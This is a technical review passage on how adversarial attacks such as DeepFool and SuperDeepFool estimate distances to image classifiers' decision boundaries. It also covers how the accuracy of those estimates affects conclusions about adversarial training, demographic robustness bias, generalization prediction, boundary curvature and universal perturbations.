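Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also attacked two ImageNet ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. The ratios in the last column come from dividing the published medians.

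| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.31 | 1.36 | 4.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.21 | 1.17 | 5.6 |
| DDN | 0.17 | 1.10 | 6.5 |
| FAB | 0.10 | 0.81 | 8.1 |
| FMN | 0.10 | 0.82 | 8.2 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 0.80 | 8.9 |

DeepFool gives about half the proportional gain that SuperDeepFool does. Rounding can't account for the difference, because SuperDeepFool's ratio is at least 8.4 even when the rounding of 0.09 is allowed for (it could be as high as 9.5), and DeepFool's is at most 4.5. Failed attacks can't account for it either, because DeepFool failed on about 1 per cent of the images on each network, too few to move a median far.

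With max-pooling, DeepFool exaggerated the proportional gain, but here it understates it because its error was larger on the ordinary ResNet-50 (a factor of 3.4) than on the adversarially trained one (1.7). A weak attack therefore doesn't always make a defence look better than it is. Whether DeepFool overstates the gain also depends on how a study expresses it. As a difference in distance, the gain is 1.05 with DeepFool and 0.71 with SuperDeepFool, so DeepFool overstates it.

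Adversarial training clearly increases the measured distance whichever attack a study uses, but the true ratio is still unknown. If a better attack lowered the ordinary network's median from 0.09 to 0.08 and left the adversarially trained network's median unchanged, the ratio would rise from about 9 to 10.

### A ranking that depends on the attack

In the same paper, two attacks each rank three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks incorrectly by distance, or at least differently from all the other attacks. The networks are the DDN-trained network of 2018, one by Augustin's group, and one by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli. Every row in the table of distances except the first includes a final search for the boundary along the perturbation.

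| Attack | DDN-trained | Augustin | Rade |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, as published | 1.02 | 1.73 | 1.36 |
| DeepFool with final search | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.13 |
| FMN | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| FAB | 0.75 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| DDN | 0.73 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| ALMA | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.06 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.73 | 0.91 | 1.04 |

DeepFool ranks Augustin's network first by a wide margin, but the other attacks find much shorter perturbations for it and all rank it below Rade's. FMN ranks the DDN-trained network first, but every other attack ranks it last. The smallest distances in the three columns, 0.71, 0.91 and 1.04, are the best available evidence for the order. A study that used only DeepFool or only FMN would have named the wrong network as the most robust.

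Small differences in measured distance are harder to interpret. Researchers have debated whether vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. With SuperDeepFool, the median distance was 0.10 for a transformer trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 for the convolutional WRN-28-10. Abdollahpoorrostam's group considers this difference negligible, but it is 11 per cent of the smaller median, and because both medians are rounded, the true difference could be anything from zero to about 24 per cent. The other attacks give the transformer an advantage of 8 to 36 per cent. All these figures come from one network of each kind, so they are weak evidence about the two architectures in general.

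### Differences between groups of people

A network may be equally accurate for two groups of people while images of one group lie closer to the decision boundary. A small amount of noise, or an attacker, would then cause more errors for that group. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) calls this robustness bias.

Nanda and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two sets of face photographs, UTKFace and Adience, from which networks predict a person's age group. Both face datasets label gender, and UTKFace also labels race. They stress that predicting age from a face is a flawed task and that these categories are crude. They used the datasets to show how the bias could arise.

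For each group, they plotted robust accuracy against the perturbation budget and compared the area under this curve with the area for everyone else. A negative score means the group is less robust. They estimated the distances with DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

Their formula divides by all of a group's images, including those the network misclassifies before any perturbation, and a better attack would not fix this weakness. Suppose the correctly classified images of two groups all lie at distance 1 from the boundary, but the network is 80 per cent accurate on one group and 60 per cent on the other. The areas are 0.8 and 0.6, so the second group looks 25 per cent less robust even though its correctly classified images are just as far away. The networks were only about 66 to 71 per cent accurate on UTKFace, so this could matter.

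Nanda and colleagues first tested the attacks on logistic regression, a linear classifier for which they could compute exact distances. Across 151 groups defined by class, race or gender, each attack matched the exact calculation in 125 cases (83 per cent) on whether the group was more or less robust than the rest. They take this as support for using attacks.

The figure of 83 per cent is surprisingly low, however. DeepFool's first step is exact for a linear classifier, so if both calculations used the same classifier, they should have agreed almost perfectly. The cause may be a detail such as applying the attack to probabilities instead of scores. Whatever the cause, the figure is a poor guide to DeepFool's error on neural networks, because that error comes from curved boundaries.

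The comparison on neural networks is more informative. Across five architectures, the two attacks agreed on the direction of the bias in 708 of 755 cases, or 94 per cent. The Carlini-Wagner attack usually finds much shorter perturbations than DeepFool on large networks, so most of these directions seem to hold when the perturbations are shorter. The count covers only the direction of each difference, so a difference could shrink by half and still count as agreement.

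The third method, randomized smoothing, replaces a network with a smoothed classifier that averages the network's answers over many noisy copies of an image. It then calculates a radius within which, with high probability, the smoothed classifier's label can't change. This radius is a lower bound on the distance to the smoothed classifier's boundary, not the original network's. On the direction of the bias, its results matched those of the attacks in about 80 per cent of cases on Adience and 73 per cent on UTKFace, but in only 54 per cent on CIFAR-100, which is close to chance. Nanda and colleagues warn against reading too much into this comparison.

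All three methods measured lower robustness for UTKFace images labelled "Black", and for those of people aged 40 to 60, than for the rest on all five networks. They measured higher robustness for images labelled "Asian" and for those of children up to 15. These are the study's most reliable findings, though the size of each difference is uncertain. Other groups, such as people aged 15 to 25, were more robust than the rest on some networks and less robust on others.

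Nanda and colleagues also reduced the measured bias by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty uses the length of DeepFool's first step to estimate each input's distance to the boundary. A network can lower this penalty by changing its gradients without moving its boundary, so showing that the groups had become more equal would require measuring the distances with an independent attack.

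### Predicting accuracy on new images

We might expect a network to classify new images correctly if similar training images lie far from the boundary. Theory supports this link for some simpler classifiers. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023) tested it on neural networks. An input margin is the distance from an image to the boundary, measured in pixel values. Researchers also study hidden margins, which they measure in the activations of an inner layer.

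The test used 550 networks from a 2020 competition, divided into eight tasks. Networks within a task had the same training images but differed in settings such as depth, and all had a training loss near zero. Mouton and colleagues averaged the margins of up to 5,000 correctly classified training images per network and asked whether networks with larger margins had higher test accuracy.

They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs the measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Without ties, a correlation of 0.66 means the measure ranks 83 per cent of pairs correctly, and 0.09 means 55 per cent, barely better than guessing. The table gives averages over the eight tasks.

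| Measure | One-step linear estimate | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| Input margin | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Constrained input margin | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Hidden margin, first layer | 0.51 | – |
| Hidden margin, all layers | 0.42 | – |

Plain input margins predicted accuracy poorly, and a more careful search for the boundary made the predictions worse. In one task, the correlation fell from 0.63 to 0.22, so a measure can predict accuracy better even when it estimates distance less well. The one-step estimate, the length of DeepFool's first step, depends on how steep the network is at the image itself, and this steepness may carry some information about accuracy that the actual distance to the boundary doesn't.

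The constrained margin is the distance from an image to the boundary when the image can move only in the few directions in which the training images vary most. Mouton and colleagues used between three and eight such directions, depending on the dataset. They argue that the nearest boundary point usually lies in a direction irrelevant to new images. In MNIST, for example, the pixels at the border are black in every training image, so a perturbation that brightens them is little help in predicting how the network will treat real digits.

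For the linear classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, the L2 margin at the origin is 2. If the input may move only along x₁, the margin is 10/3 because only the slope of 3 matters. Mouton and colleagues restrict DeepFool in the same way, keeping only the part of each gradient that lies in the chosen directions. They also take a quarter of each step, which reduces overshooting, and clip the pixels to their valid range.

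DeepFool raised the average correlation for constrained margins from 0.58 to 0.66. A likely reason is that the boundary is much farther away when an image can move in only a few directions. Restricting a CIFAR-10 image to five random directions out of 3,072 would make the distance about 25 times longer, by the square-root rule for random subspaces. The directions used here are not random, but a straight-line estimate from the starting point can be further off over any long distance. Clipping matters for the same reason. It made little difference to plain margins, but on one task it raised the constrained correlation from 0.47 to 0.60.

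Constrained margins beat both versions of hidden margins on six of the eight tasks, but did badly on one, with a correlation of 0.23. On several tasks, shallow and deep networks followed separate trends, so constrained margins are less reliable for comparing networks of different depths.

The negative finding about plain margins still holds when DeepFool replaces a crude estimate, but it might not hold with an accurate one. Smaller steps correct DeepFool's overshooting but not its direction, and if the remaining error varies with a network's settings, it could hide a real correlation. Repeating the analysis with SuperDeepFool or ALMA on a few of the tasks would test this. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) later reaches the same conclusion about input margins and adds that errors in the one-step estimate can change how a margin measure ranks networks.

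### Points computed on the boundary

Some researchers treat finding the nearest boundary point as a general optimisation problem instead of using an attack. They minimise the distance to the input, subject to two classes having equal scores. *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (2019) calls such a point a flip point. It uses the closest flip point to explain which changes to an input would alter the network's classification, and the distance to that point to identify the most and least influential training examples. Because this selection compares individual examples, even random errors in the distances could change it.

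In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used flip points to test the common simplifying assumption that the boundary is flat near the input. They found that boundaries can be highly non-linear even locally, so explanations based on a linear regression fitted around an input can be unreliable.

Reports differ on how much computing time a direct search takes. *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (2020), which uses flip points to check a model's treatment of individuals and groups, reports less than a second per point on a 2017 laptop. Mouton and colleagues describe the approach as more precise than linear estimates but very slow for images, where an earlier study had to reduce the number of inputs first. Both reports can be right, since the amount of computation grows with the size of the model and its input.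 A direct search can also settle in a local minimum, so it doesn't guarantee the smallest distance.

### Curvature and connected regions

Researchers also use attacks to find points on the boundary where they can study its shape. In 2018, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Frossard and Soatto reported in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* that the boundary near an image is flat in most directions and curved in only a few. They also reported that the images a network assigns to one class seem to form a single connected region.

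The finding about regions does not depend on minimal perturbations. Any path between two images along which the label never changes shows that they belong to the same region, even if the path is not the shortest one.

The curvature finding is more vulnerable to error, because if an attack stops at a boundary point two or three times too far away, the curvature there may differ from that at the nearest point. SuperDeepFool offers some indirect support for the finding, since its projection step treats the boundary as flat and would not have shortened perturbations so much if that approximation were badly wrong. But on the larger CIFAR-10 networks, its perturbations met the boundary at about 40 degrees from the perpendicular, so the approximation is far from perfect. Measuring curvature at the endpoints of several attacks would test the finding directly.

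DeepFool can be inaccurate even when the boundary is flat in most directions. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured a normalised curvature, defined as the largest rate at which the gradient changes divided by the gradient's length. For an ordinary network the average was 74. As a rough guide, this allows a radius of curvature as short as 1/74, or 0.014, while typical boundary distances on such networks are around 0.09. If ten of the 3,071 directions along a CIFAR-10 boundary had a curvature of 74 and the rest were flat, the mean would be only 0.24, but those ten could greatly change the gradient's direction between the image and the boundary. This may also explain why Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found strong local non-linearity while the 2018 study found a mostly flat boundary, though the two studies used different networks.

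Researchers can calculate this normalised curvature at the original image, so differences in attack quality do not affect the measurement. It fell from 74 to 4.3 for the DDN-trained network and to 1.7 for the one trained on SuperDeepFool's examples. Max-pooling lowered it from 23 to 15. These results agree with the measured gains in distance, but lower curvature alone does not prove that the boundary is farther away.

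### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that changes a network's label on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 and built such perturbations from repeated runs of DeepFool. Their algorithm starts with a perturbation v = 0 and goes through a set of images. For each image x, if x + v still has the original label of x, DeepFool finds a small extra perturbation that pushes x + v over the boundary, and the algorithm adds it to v. If v then exceeds a set size, the algorithm shrinks it back to that size. It repeats its pass through the images until v changes the label on enough of them.

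Adding v to new images and counting the changed labels tests the main claim. If most labels change, a universal perturbation of that size exists, even if the DeepFool steps used to find it were far from minimal. A better attack could only strengthen the claim, by changing more labels or by changing as many with a smaller v. The size of v is therefore an upper bound on the size of the smallest universal perturbation, and comparing it between networks raises the same problems as comparing ordinary distances.

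The proposed explanation depends more on DeepFool. The 2016 study suggested that the directions perpendicular to the boundary are similar for many images, and used each image's perturbation as its perpendicular direction. This step is doubtful because DeepFool's perturbations are often far from perpendicular on larger networks. But the study also drew random perturbations from the few directions that the images had in common, and these fooled far more images than fully random ones did. That result again comes from counting the images whose labels changed, so it holds even if the shared directions are not perpendicular to the boundary.

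### Checks that a study can report

The simplest check is to repeat the analysis with attacks that work in different ways. For each image, the shortest perturbation found by any attack is the best estimate of the distance to the boundary, but each attack's results are worth reporting too. If DeepFool and ALMA give different rankings, as they do for Augustin's and Rade's networks, readers should know that the conclusion depends on the attack.

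A line search back to the boundary takes little computation, since it needs class scores but no gradients. On four CIFAR-10 networks, it shortened DeepFool's perturbations by 15 to 19 per cent and SuperDeepFool's by at most 10 per cent. The search can't correct a bad direction, so DeepFool's perturbations were still 54 per cent longer than SuperDeepFool's on Augustin's network but only 9 per cent longer on Rade's. Because of this uneven gap, DeepFool's ranking of the networks stayed wrong.

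The angle between the perturbation and the gradient at the boundary can reveal such a difference. A study that compares two networks or two groups should report the angles separately for each. If the angles are close to zero for one network and around 80 degrees for the other, the attack has probably overstated the second network's distance by more. Similar angles make such a difference less likely but don't rule it out, because a perturbation can be perpendicular to a part of the boundary that isn't the nearest.

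Showing that one network is farther from its decision boundary than another requires a lower bound on the first network's distance. Suppose proofs and attacks place network A's distance between 0.4 and 0.9 and network B's between 0.1 and 0.3. A is certainly farther from its boundary, because its lower bound exceeds B's upper bound, but the ratio between the two distances could be anything from about 1.3 to 9.
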